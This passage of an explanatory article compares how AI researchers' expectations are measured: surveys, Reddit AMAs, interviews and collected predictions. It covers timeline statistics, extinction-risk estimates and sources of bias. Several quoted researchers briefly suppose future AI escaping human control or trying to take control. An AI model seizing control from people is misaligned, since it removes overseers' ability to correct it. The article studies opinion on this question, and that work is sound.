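# What AI researchers expect of future AI: surveys, AMAs and structured expert elicitation compared

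## What it means to measure researchers' expectations

Measuring AI researchers' expectations is a form of opinion research. It records what people who work on artificial intelligence think the technology will be able to do, by when, and with what consequences for everyone else. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Donald Michie (1973) saw no objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop, so he thought one could only record "samples of subjective opinion" and list questions that more objective studies might examine.

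The kinds of evidence differ mainly in how much the organiser controls. In an AMA ("ask me anything"), a named person or team answers questions that anyone may post online. For interviews and collections of published predictions, an editor chooses whom to include. An open poll asks everyone the same questions, but anyone may respond. A survey sent to a defined population starts from a list, such as all recent authors at certain conferences, so the organiser at least knows who did not respond. Structured expert elicitation has the strictest rules. Chosen experts answer fixed questions with probabilities, in set rounds, and the organisers combine the answers by a stated rule and, where they can, score them against actual events.

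Michie's own sample, from 1972, consisted of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describe them as participants in a lecture series at University College London. Michie's article grew out of lectures there, but he does not say that he polled the audience. A year later Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, presented a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see one another's answers in between. Katja Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, knew of no other survey about human-level AI until three decades after Michie's. Small conference polls followed from 2006 on, one of them with 21 participants. In 2012 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom gathered 170 responses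 from several groups, and in 2016 Grace and colleagues got 352 from authors at two machine learning conferences. That was the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Grace has led four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she recounts in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has since run monthly surveys.

### One researcher, the field, and the future

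People use the phrase "AI researchers expect" for three different claims: that a particular researcher believes something, that researchers as a group believe it, and that it will happen.

In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI laboratories. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10%. In the ESPAI round of December 2024, the median answer to a question about extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10% and the mean was 18%. The interview figures show what Irving and Nanda believe, and the survey figures show what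 the respondents believe and, if the sample is good, what the field believes. Neither set of figures measures the danger itself. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, points out that the survey probabilities do not come from measurable frequencies.

Members of a group hold a range of beliefs, which a survey report usually summarises with the median, the middle answer, or the mean, the average, which a few very high answers can pull upwards. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) gives 5% as the mean answer to the extinction question in the 2023 survey. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 5% and 10% as medians for questions of this type, and a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for a closely related question. Neither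 the median nor the mean shows how much the experts disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% likelihood that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

People easily mistake a group's belief about an event for the probability of the event. VentureBeat's headline *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* presents an average of opinions as the chance that the thing will happen. Specialists do this too. The announcement *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader correctly objected that the panel had estimated what share of its own members would later agree that the rapid scenario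 had come about, which is different from the probability of the scenario.

### Who counts as an expert

There is no agreed definition of an AI expert, so each organiser sets one by choosing whom to approach. ESPAI surveys people who recently published at leading AI venues. Palisade's interviewers chose people with experience inside a frontier laboratory. The Generation Lab surveyed 216 computer science professors in 2023. LEAP's experts include economists and technologists as well as computer scientists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Some studies also recruit superforecasters, who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments but may not know much about AI.

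These groups don't have clear boundaries. One group Müller and Bostrom polled for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* was the 88 participants of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, about fifteen of whom belonged to a workshop on the web and philosophy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. They excluded as non-experts seven respondents who worked in fields such as human resources, sales and journalism, but kept graduate students, executives and founders.

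These choices affect the results. In a survey by Toby Walsh, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, two groups of experts gave median dates of 2065 and 2061 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, while readers of an online article about a poker-playing program gave 2039. Answers also differ within the profession. In the 2018 survey, people at a conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at two general AI conferences. They may have known more about the subject, or people who already think human-level AI is near may be more likely to attend a conference about it. The survey results do not show which explanation is right. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

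Which group deserves the most weight depends on the question. Laboratory employees may know about systems that outsiders have not seen, but their employment may also bias them. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Published authors know the techniques and their history, but Grace and colleagues call those they surveyed "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's course.

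### What form an answer can take

Researchers can answer in free text, as in an AMA or an interview, which lets them give reasons and conditions but makes their answers hard to aggregate. Analysts can count how often a theme comes up, but this doesn't measure the same thing as asking about it directly. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open question. In the latest ESPAI round, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment. The samples differ, but the two results could be consistent even if they didn't, because someone can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry more, day to day, about other things.

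A date is easier to compare if everyone means the same thing by it. In the conference poll reported in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), the median estimates were 2028 for a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. A researcher who just says "2050" could mean any of these levels of confidence.

Asking respondents to choose between categories avoids false precision but loses information. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that Michie's respondents split roughly evenly between expecting human-level systems in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50. (It is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.) Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". We can no longer find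 out whether "substantial" meant 5% or 50%. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that 41% of those polled at AI@50, a 2006 conference, said computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said "never". The median answer is therefore "more than 50 years", which can't be converted into a specific year. An October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the trade site Cybernews still used categories. Playtech's Romanian report on it, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, says that 22.3% thought artificial general intelligence already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Because it had so few respondents, the poll is more useful as an example of the format than as a guide to the field.

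Asking for the probability of a stated event ("how likely is X by 2040?") removes much of this vagueness. A respondent's probabilities for several years trace a curve that shows how likely they think the event is to have happened by each date. Most well-known timeline figures come from such curves.

### Two milestones and two ways of asking

ESPAI asks researchers about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, ESPAI asks respondents to ignore anything that inherently requires a human, such as sitting on a jury. It also asks them to consider feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could arrive while most people still have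 jobs.

Surveys can define the same term differently. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* uses the term in reporting answers from the general public, but its definition requires only that machines do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. This is a lower bar than requiring machines to do every task, and to do it cheaply.

There are also two ways to ask when a milestone will come. A fixed-years question asks how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 50 years, while a fixed-probabilities question asks how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Each ESPAI respondent gets only one of the two versions. If respondents had a settled probability curve in mind, the version should not matter, because both ask for points on the same curve.

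### What "50% by 2047" means

The 2023 ESPAI round produced the often-repeated forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, which Grace and colleagues reached in three steps. The December 2024 round, published in September 2026, moved the date to 2042.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using the gamma distribution, a standard two-parameter family that starts at zero and can have a long tail to the right. Call the fitted curve for person $i$ $F_i(t)$, the chance that HLMI is feasible by year $t$. Finally they averaged the curves of all $n$ respondents,

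$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t),$$

and looked for the year in which the average reaches one half. With 1,714 respondents, that year was 2047. The same average curve reaches 10% in 2027.

The year 2047 is therefore when the averaged curve reaches a 50% chance that HLMI has arrived. This does not mean that half of the researchers expect HLMI by then. If three researchers put the chance by that year at 95%, 45% and 10%, their average is 50%, even though two of the three think HLMI will probably not have arrived. Nor is 2047 the year in which researchers think HLMI is most likely to appear. Respondents were also told to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", so the figure leaves out futures in which a war or a collapse stops research.

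The confidence band around the published curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues warn that it narrowed because the larger sample gave a more precise estimate of the average, not because researchers' views converged.

Fitting a gamma curve builds in the assumption that HLMI will eventually arrive, because the curve always climbs towards 100%. It cannot easily represent the view of a respondent who thinks HLMI may never come. In the 2018 conference survey, 15 of 164 respondents gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues read as "never".

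AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a single year. Surveyed experts think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but likely (80%) by 2103. This range of 2048 to 2103 can't be mistaken for a fixed date, but it pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, so it is not just a wider version of the 2047 estimate.

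### Where error comes in

There are five ways a published number can be an inaccurate measure of what researchers believe, regardless of whether those beliefs are correct.

- Coverage is how much of the group of interest could have been invited at all. ESPAI draws its invitations from publication lists, and researchers at frontier companies, who publish less than they used to, are probably too few in it.
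- Self-selection is people deciding for themselves whether to speak. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed were mostly people with something they wanted to say.
- Non-response bias arises when invited people who do not answer hold different views from those who do. The December 2024 ESPAI invitation went to 19,874 addresses and drew 2,052 responses, about 10%, so a great deal rides on whether the other 90% think alike.
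- Wording can change an answer even where the substance of the question stays the same, which is called a framing effect. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities version put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away and the fixed-years version put it 34 years away.
- Aggregation is the rule that turns many answers into one. For a 50% chance of AI systems that can together do 90% of paid human tasks, the median answer in the 2018 conference survey was 25 years and the mean was 65, from the same respondents.

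## AMAs: what researchers say when the public asks

In an AMA, strangers write the questions and the host decides which ones to answer. Most AMAs take place on Reddit, a discussion site divided into thousands of forums called subreddits. The host opens a thread, says who they are and invites questions, and the session usually ends within hours. Several people have made choices by the time an answer about the future of AI reaches a newspaper, and only some of those choices are recorded.

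### From the host to the headline

Some hosts volunteer and others are persuaded. On r/AskScience, scientists apply through a form, and moderators may decline an AMA for any reason. More is known about r/science, which ran AMAs from January 2014 to May 2018. Hara, Abbazio and Perkins (2019), in *An emerging form of public engagement with science*, identified 315 scientists who hosted there in 2016 and 2017. Four in five worked at American institutions. Seventy of the 315 completed a survey, in which the most common reason for hosting was encouragement from colleagues. About 95% of respondents called the experience positive and none called it negative, though Hara and colleagues suspect that hosts who had a worse time didn't reply.

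Companies tend to host AMAs when they have something to launch. In a forum notice, OpenAI announced its January 2025 session, *Reddit AMA with OpenAI’s Sam Altman, Mark Chen, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan*, as one hour of questions about its o3-mini model, "the future of AI", and anything else "within reason". Nobody publishes a list of the researchers who refused an invitation, were turned away by moderators, or never thought of hosting, so AMAs have no response rate for hosts.

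Anyone with a Reddit account can ask a question in an AMA, but Reddit's users are mostly young and about two thirds are men, according to the figures Hara and colleagues cite. Moderators and automatic filters also delete some of what users post. In *Addressing immediate public coronavirus (COVID-19) concerns through social media*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied an AMA that two emergency physicians held in March 2020. They could analyse 522 of the thread's 1,104 comments. They excluded a few themselves, such as thank-you notes, but moderators and spam filters had removed others, and later readers can't tell what those said.

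Users also vote posts up or down, and the balance of votes determines how high a question appears on the page. Votes also determine whether the public finds the session. McCloskey recounts in *Why science communicators should mourn the loss of reddit's Ask Me Anything* (2018) that the head moderator of r/science admitted to hiding other popular posts so that AMAs would rank higher on Reddit. When Reddit made this harder and made more forums compete for its front page, questions dwindled and r/science ended the series. Vote totals are public, but they measure what Reddit users like. When the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber hosted an AMA in 2015, the most popular question was why his group didn't post its code online.

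At some events, one person selects the questions instead of the audience voting on them. *A report on the first virtual PLDI conference* (2020) describes how the organiser of the programming languages conference arranged AMAs with 15 well-known members of the field. Attendees posted questions in a chat channel, and a colleague read a selection aloud to the guest. Every guest got more questions than would fit into the usual 20 minutes.

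The largest cut comes from hosts, who leave most questions unanswered. *A Study of Question Effectiveness Using Reddit "Ask Me Anything" Threads* (Arumae, Qi and Liu, 2018) extracted 420,219 single-sentence questions from 67,723 threads dated 2009 to 2016, counting only those posted while the host was still active. It reports that hosts answered about 26%, but this is an average of yearly rates that gives 2009, with 697 questions, the same weight as 2013, with 109,969. The rate across all the questions pooled is about 21%. *Want Answers?* (Danish, Dahiya and Talukdar, 2015) examined the 50 most upvoted sessions in each of four groups (actors, authors, directors and politicians) and found that hosts answered 10% of 118,216 questions.

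Scientists seem to answer a larger share of questions, although the samples are small. In six r/science sessions that Hara and colleagues coded by hand, the share answered ranged from 18% to 74%. The 18% came from a chemist working alone, who wrote a paragraph or more per answer, and the 74% from a team of six. A host with a low rate may simply have too many questions to answer, rather than be dodging them. A marine biologist writing in American Scientist's *Ask Me Anything about Science Outreach* (2019) got more than 600 in three hours.

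Danish and colleagues trained a statistical model to distinguish the questions AMA hosts answered from those they didn't, and scored it by how often it ranked a random answered question above a random unanswered one. Guessing scores 0.50. A question's length scored 0.51 and its politeness 0.52, so neither mattered much. Timing scored 0.65 and similarity to earlier questions 0.66, with hosts more likely to answer questions that were early or original. Politicians answered 31.5% of the questions in a cluster about campaign money and 2.4% of those in a cluster about wages and jobs. These were the extremes from a large number of automatically generated clusters, so the gap may reflect chance rather than evasion.

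In a more direct test, Arumae and colleagues took 300 pairs of questions that users had posted next to each other in the same thread, where the host had answered only one, and asked five paid workers to guess which. The workers agreed with one another fairly well, with at least four of the five making the same choice in 63% of pairs, compared with 37.5% expected by chance. But the majority choice matched the host's in only 55% of pairs, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a sample this size. Arumae and colleagues suggest that hosts may choose questions that let them promote their own opinions. The data are consistent with that, but also with hosts choosing questions they can answer quickly, or choosing more or less at random.

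Unlike most interviews, AMAs usually leave skipped questions on the page, so readers can count them and see what they were about. Hosts rarely explain why they skipped a question, though, and a reply may address only part of what was asked. In OpenAI's October 2024 session, a user asked why the company had become more closed and whether powerful models would inevitably reach bad actors. Sam Altman, the chief executive, discussed open source and safety thresholds but did not address whether that outcome was inevitable.

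Altman also said in that session that OpenAI had good releases coming "later this year" but nothing it would call GPT-5, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was achievable with current hardware. AIwire's *Sam Altman Says No GPT-5 This Year in Reddit AMA* (2024) printed these answers nearly word for word. The headline of TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 won’t be coming in 2025, according to Sam Altman* got the year wrong and replaced AGI with "superintelligence". The article itself quotes both answers correctly, but it credits Altman with a remark about autonomous systems that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, made.

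An accurate quotation can also leave out the speaker's caveats. After the January 2025 session, Fortune ran the headline *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025), which gave his view of the company's secrecy. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, copied out the whole answer, in which Altman offered this as his own view ("I personally think") and added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter wasn't the company's highest priority. This last step is the easiest to correct because anyone can check the AMA thread, though few readers of a headline will.

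### What AI researchers have said

Yann LeCun, then at New York University and Facebook, answered questions on Reddit in May 2014. The machine learning blog FastML published a selection, *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, often without the questions. LeCun named language understanding, video, and control and planning as the next frontiers for deep learning. He expected the biggest applications of the coming decade to be natural language and dialogue systems, self-driving cars and robots. On AGI, he mostly warned against being fooled by people who claim to have a solution, and suggested asking them for their error rates on standard tests. The selection gives no date for human-level AI, and readers can't tell from it whether anyone asked him for one.

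Schmidhuber began his Reddit AMA on 4 March 2015 and kept answering for days. In FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he guessed that there is "no lasting way of controlling" systems much smarter than humans. He was still optimistic and hoped for few conflicts of goals, because he expected very intelligent AIs to be interested mostly in one another, as people are mostly interested in people and not in ants, and because space offers them far more resources than the thin layer of the Earth where humans live.

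In another session, three scientists who had worked together on a method to stop neural networks forgetting old skills answered a question about the fear that AI would end the human race. Jeff Clune wrote that people would eventually build machines as smart as themselves, "whether it takes years or centuries", and that it was an open question whether those machines would live alongside us or try to take control. Kai Olav Ellefsen agreed with him. Jean-Baptiste Mouret thought general AI was far off and was more frightened by the autonomy that people give to "dumb machines". Vice reported these as two completely different answers. They differ in emphasis but are compatible, since "years or centuries" allows for a distant date and a person can worry about both present-day weapons and future superintelligence. Nobody asked the three to give a numerical estimate for the same event, so the session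 doesn't show how far apart they were.

Some of the most widely covered AMA answers about AI came from a physicist, Stephen Hawking. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces six of his answers and lists MSNBC, the Huffington Post, the Independent and Time among the outlets that covered them. Hawking said that the real risk was competence rather than malice. He also said that AI researchers had no consensus on how long human-level AI would take, and told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure. Hawking was not an AI researcher himself, and surveys are a better way to check his claim about consensus.

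OpenAI's sessions were mainly about products. A summary on the company's own forum, *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024), starts with GPT-5 and the plans for OpenAI's two model series. Altman expected that agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, would feel like "the next giant breakthrough", and Weil called them a big theme for 2025. One user asked what Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's departed chief scientist, had seen, a reference to a running joke that he left because something alarmed him. Altman replied "The transcendent future" and then praised Sutskever.

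In January 2025 Altman came closer to a statement about risk. Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s Reddit AMA* quotes him as finding a fast takeoff, a rapid burst of AI systems improving AI systems, "more plausible than I thought a couple of years ago". Another reply was that scientists understood the models' limits and would not feed a model's output straight into a nuclear calculation. Vice's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says they've been on the wrong side* reported that Altman raised the prospect of more openness and then ignored other questions about it.

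Readers of an AMA can't always tell which answers are official. When the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, took questions in the comments of the blog Astral Codex Ten, its answers looked like everyone else's comments. One reader posted a list of the team's five members so that others could recognise them.

### Turning an answer into a forecast

To be scored later, a forecast must specify an event, a date and a probability. Schmidhuber gave one of the most detailed replies in these sessions when asked where machine learning would be in 5, 10 and 20 years, so his reply is a fair test of whether AMA answers meet that standard.

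He skipped the 10-year part as too difficult and answered for 2035. He wrote that if Moore's law held, computers would by then be more than 10,000 times faster at the same price. With that much power, he expected huge recurrent neural networks (networks with internal loops, his own speciality) to take in many streams of speech, text and video at once, and to keep learning new skills on top of old ones.

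Schmidhuber described 2035 because the person asking had said "20 years". He never said whether he expected what he described to arrive in 2034 or in 2022.

We could restate Schmidhuber's prediction as an event: "By the end of 2035, a recurrent neural network on dedicated hardware analyses speech, text and video together and continually learns new skills." A judge would need to know how many streams and skills are enough, and whether the system must be in commercial use or only in a laboratory. A worse problem would arise if a network of a different design did all of this, because Schmidhuber might say he had been right about what mattered, but a strict judge would have to mark him wrong.

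The probability is missing altogether. "I expect" presumably means more than 50%, but it applies only if Moore's law holds, and a factor of 10,000 in 20 years requires speed to double every 18 months. (Doubling every two years gives a factor of about 1,000.) If $E$ is the event and $M$ is Moore's law holding at that rate, then

$$P(E)=P(E\mid M)\,P(M)+P(E\mid \text{not }M)\,P(\text{not }M).$$

His answer bears on the first term and gives no values for the other quantities. Say we read "I expect" as 90% and give Moore's law even odds. Then $P(E)$ could be anywhere from 45% to 95%, depending on how likely the networks were to succeed without the faster hardware, and we chose both inputs ourselves. At the end he wrote that he had "no idea what is going to happen". He may have meant only the effects on society, which he had just been discussing, or his technical forecast as well.

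Other answers fare no better.

| Answer | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2014: dialogue systems, self-driving cars and robots will be the biggest applications | No measure of "biggest" | The coming decade, set by the question | None |
| Clune: people will build machines as smart as themselves | No test of "smart" | "Years or centuries" | Near certainty, eventually |
| Altman, October 2024: AGI is achievable with current hardware | AGI and "current hardware" both undefined | None | None |
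| Altman, January 2025: a fast takeoff is more plausible than he had thought | No speed given | None | Higher than before, with neither level stated |

In *Sam Altman Says AGI Is “Achievable With Current Hardware”*, Tangermann called the October answer "fairly empty" because Altman did not say which hardware he meant. The answer is also very hard to refute, because AGI could be achievable even if no one ever achieves it. The January answer at least gives the direction of a change, but not its size, since it would be true of someone who had moved from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 60%.

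Altman's answer about GPT-5 does pass, or nearly pass, the test. It has an event (OpenAI releases a model under that name), a date (the end of 2024) and near certainty. But OpenAI decides what it releases and what to call it, so Altman was announcing a plan, and his answer is little evidence of how well anyone at the company can predict the technology.

### Reasons and unexpected questions

AMAs are still useful because they show why a person believes what they do, which questionnaires do badly. If Schmidhuber had only ticked a box for low risk, readers wouldn't have known that his optimism depended on robots preferring the asteroid belt. Knowing his reason, a reader can object to it, for instance by pointing out that humans have harmed plenty of animals they took no interest in. Hawking had used nearly that example, with ants in the way of a hydroelectric project, to argue for the opposite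 conclusion. A pair of percentages would not have shown that both men thought future AIs might care about us as little as we care about ants, but disagreed about whether that is good news.

When a user asked whether models would always make things up, Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, explained that models learn from human writing, in which people sometimes state confidently what they aren't sure of. He said training could reward a model for avoiding false statements wherever a program can check them. If he is right, the problem should shrink fastest where checking is easy.

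Users can also press a host. One asked Schmidhuber whether he still believed his old statement that attempts to guarantee only friendly AIs "seem doomed", and whether it would be better not to publish a recipe for self-improving AI. He referred the user to his optimistic answer and said that the biggest threat to humans would come from other humans. Such follow-ups happen less often than the format allows. Lai and colleagues found that the two physicians they studied mostly answered opening questions and left the later discussion to other users, and Hara and colleagues saw a similar pattern.

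AMAs include questions that someone drafting a survey about dates could easily miss. In 2015, a user asked Hawking whether automation would leave large numbers of people without work, and he replied that the outcome depended on how the wealth from machines was shared. A biologist asked him why a designed system would want to reproduce or take over when it hadn't evolved to. Survey designers could benefit from reading a few AMAs, including the unanswered questions, before choosing their own questions.

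### Named and anonymous answers

An AMA host normally answers under a real name. The r/science moderators checked hosts' credentials, and OpenAI linked to a post on X as proof of identity. Survey reports usually give only totals, so readers can't tell who gave which answer.

When an AMA host is named, readers know what the host has worked on, can look up earlier statements, and can check the predictions in ten years. They can also see what the host stands to gain. Tangermann pointed out that much of OpenAI's valuation depends on the promise of AGI, so it suits Altman to say that the kind of hardware the company is already paying for will be enough. Hosts also have interests other than money. Schmidhuber's forecast for 2035 relied on the type of network his own group had developed, though he prefaced several answers with a warning about his bias, and LeCun called one rival company "mostly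 hype".

Even when we know that a speaker has an interest, we can't tell how far to correct for it, or in which direction. An executive may talk up progress to please investors, or play down danger to avoid regulation. An employee may keep quiet so as not to embarrass colleagues. Altman's "we believe" in October 2024 could be the company's position or his own, while in January 2025 he took care to speak for himself.

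Some people in the industry prefer to speak anonymously. By late July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a public statement about the pace of AI development, 267 of them anonymously. Their reasons aren't recorded, and signing a statement is different from giving a forecast, but an AMA would probably never have reached these 267. Anonymous respondents have less reason to exaggerate, but also less reason to spend time on their answers.

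No one seems to have directly tested how much anonymity affects researchers' forecasts about AI. Comparing AMA answers with survey answers can't isolate that effect, because the people and the questions also differ. A proper test would take one list of researchers, tell a random half that their names would appear beside their answers, and ask everyone for the same probabilities.

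## Interviews, collected predictions and open polls

An interviewer can ask everyone the same questions, whereas different AMA hosts get different ones. Asking the same questions makes the answers easier to compare. It also makes a missing answer more informative, because the person is known to have been asked.

### Interviews

Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel emailed written questions to academics and AI researchers on behalf of LessWrong, a community blog long concerned with the risks of AI. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, reproduces the last version of the questions and the covering email, in which Kruel asked each "noted expert" for permission to publish the answers and listed the people he had already interviewed. He asked by what years they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming,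 assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. He also asked how fast such an AI might improve itself and how likely it was to cause human extinction. Schmidhuber, who hosted the 2015 AMA, was one of the respondents.

AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* lists 37 interviewees, 20 of whom gave a full set of years. Their median answers were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* separates "AGI researchers", who work explicitly on general intelligence, from other AI researchers. Among Kruel's interviewees, the median was 2031 for AGI researchers and 2062 for the others. The 2035 median therefore depends a good deal on how many of each group Kruel reached and which of them were willing to give numbers.

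The answers to the extinction question are harder to tabulate. Tim Finin gave 0.001. Pat Hayes gave zero and called the idea ludicrous. Pei Wang didn't think it made much sense to talk about probability here, and Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance but thought their survival would depend on whether the robots chose to keep some of them. Kruel had asked for a conditional probability: the chance of extinction given that someone builds an AI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved safe. A low answer could mean that the respondent thought such an AI would probably be harmless, or that they ignored the condition and didn't expect anyone to build one. William Uther replied that "Terminator"-style machines running amok were not a very likely scenario, which fits either reading. In a live conversation, Kruel could have asked him which he meant.

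Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers live in February and March 2022. According to Gates's *Interviews*, 92 of them came from randomly selected submissions to NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and the other five came from recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) describes the procedure for the first eleven. Each person got a cold email, a payment, and a Zoom call of 40 to 60 minutes that followed an approximate script. People still had to accept the invitation, but this approach reaches researchers who would never host an AMA. Of the 97 interviewees, 38 were doctoral students, and only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.

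Gates asked whether AI general enough to replace, say, a chief executive or a scientist would ever exist, and if so when. Seventy-three people said at some point that it would. Of these, 32% put it within 50 years, 40% between 50 and 200 years away, and 18% further off, while 28% gave a very wide range. (The shares total more than 100% because some people gave more than one answer.) Thirty people said at some point that it would never happen, and nine of them also said that it would. Gates also asked about the alignment argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At least 18 people called this argument valid at one point in the conversation and invalid at another.

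A questionnaire would have recorded one answer from each of those 18 people but not their hesitation. Gates noticed that most of the conference authors hadn't thought much about the world 50 years from now, so some were probably forming an opinion during the call instead of reporting one they already had.

This gives the interviewer a lot of influence. Before asking about timing, Gates gave a short history of progress from 2012 to the language model GPT-3, along with reasons why progress might continue and the possibility that it would hit a limit. Gates also presented arguments for concern about AI and asked participants to respond. When Gates followed up five to six months later, 51% of participants reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is encouraging for outreach, which interested Gates, but it makes it harder to measure what researchers thought beforehand.

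Gates also adapted the questions to the person. People who had rejected the arguments for concern were less likely to be asked whether they might work on alignment themselves, because Gates didn't want to frustrate them. Of the 55 people with an answer, 13 (24%) were potentially interested, but if none of the remaining 42 were, the share of the whole group would be 13%. One assistant, who knew who had said what, did most of the sorting of remarks into categories, and Gates checked only some of it. The transcripts are a good source for how researchers reason about AI, but the percentages are much less reliable than a sample of 97 would suggest.

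### Collected predictions

Many researchers have published predictions about AI, which can be collected without interviews. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for these predictions. They found 257, going back to the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a timeline for human-level AI.

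To compare the 95 predictions, Armstrong and Sotala assigned each a single "median" year, which often took some guesswork. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong gives "within thirty years" and "during this century" as examples of phrases that could mean either a range or an end date. He always chose a date the person had named or the midpoint of a range. AI Impacts points out that this method can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

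Armstrong and Sotala found that people most often predicted AI was 15 to 25 years away. Their other conclusion, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* pointed out the error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. One column recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and 62 entries were marked "expert authority", apparently meaning that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. The analysis treated these 62 predictions as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. Schmidhuber and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups because they had given reasons for some predictions and not for others.

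Armstrong then regrouped an edited version of the data by each person's field. Of the AGI researchers' predictions, 54% were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. He called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages don't mean much, but they don't support the claim that all groups predict alike.

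AI Impacts produced the edited version, which contains 65 predictions. The editing removed duplicates, survey medians entered as one person's view, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also replaced the single "median" year with two dates: the earliest year by which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not, and the latest year by which it implies that AI is less likely than not. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second date, while "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives both. The median is 2037 for the first date and 2033 for the second.

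Then AI Impacts used the dataset to check whether people who volunteer a prediction expect AI sooner than similar people who answer a survey. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to directly comparing volunteered and solicited views. For the survey side, AI Impacts used Kruel's interviews and five other sources. Three were conference polls: AI@50 in 2006, one at a conference on artificial general intelligence in 2009 (AGI-09), and Sandberg and Bostrom's in 2011. The fourth was futurist Bruce Klein's 2007 online poll, with 888 responses from what AI Impacts calls "friends" of an unspecified nature. The last was the Bainbridge survey, which AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* describes as covering 26 expert technologists.

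| Survey | Main participants | Median in survey | Median in similar people's statements | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 | +11 |
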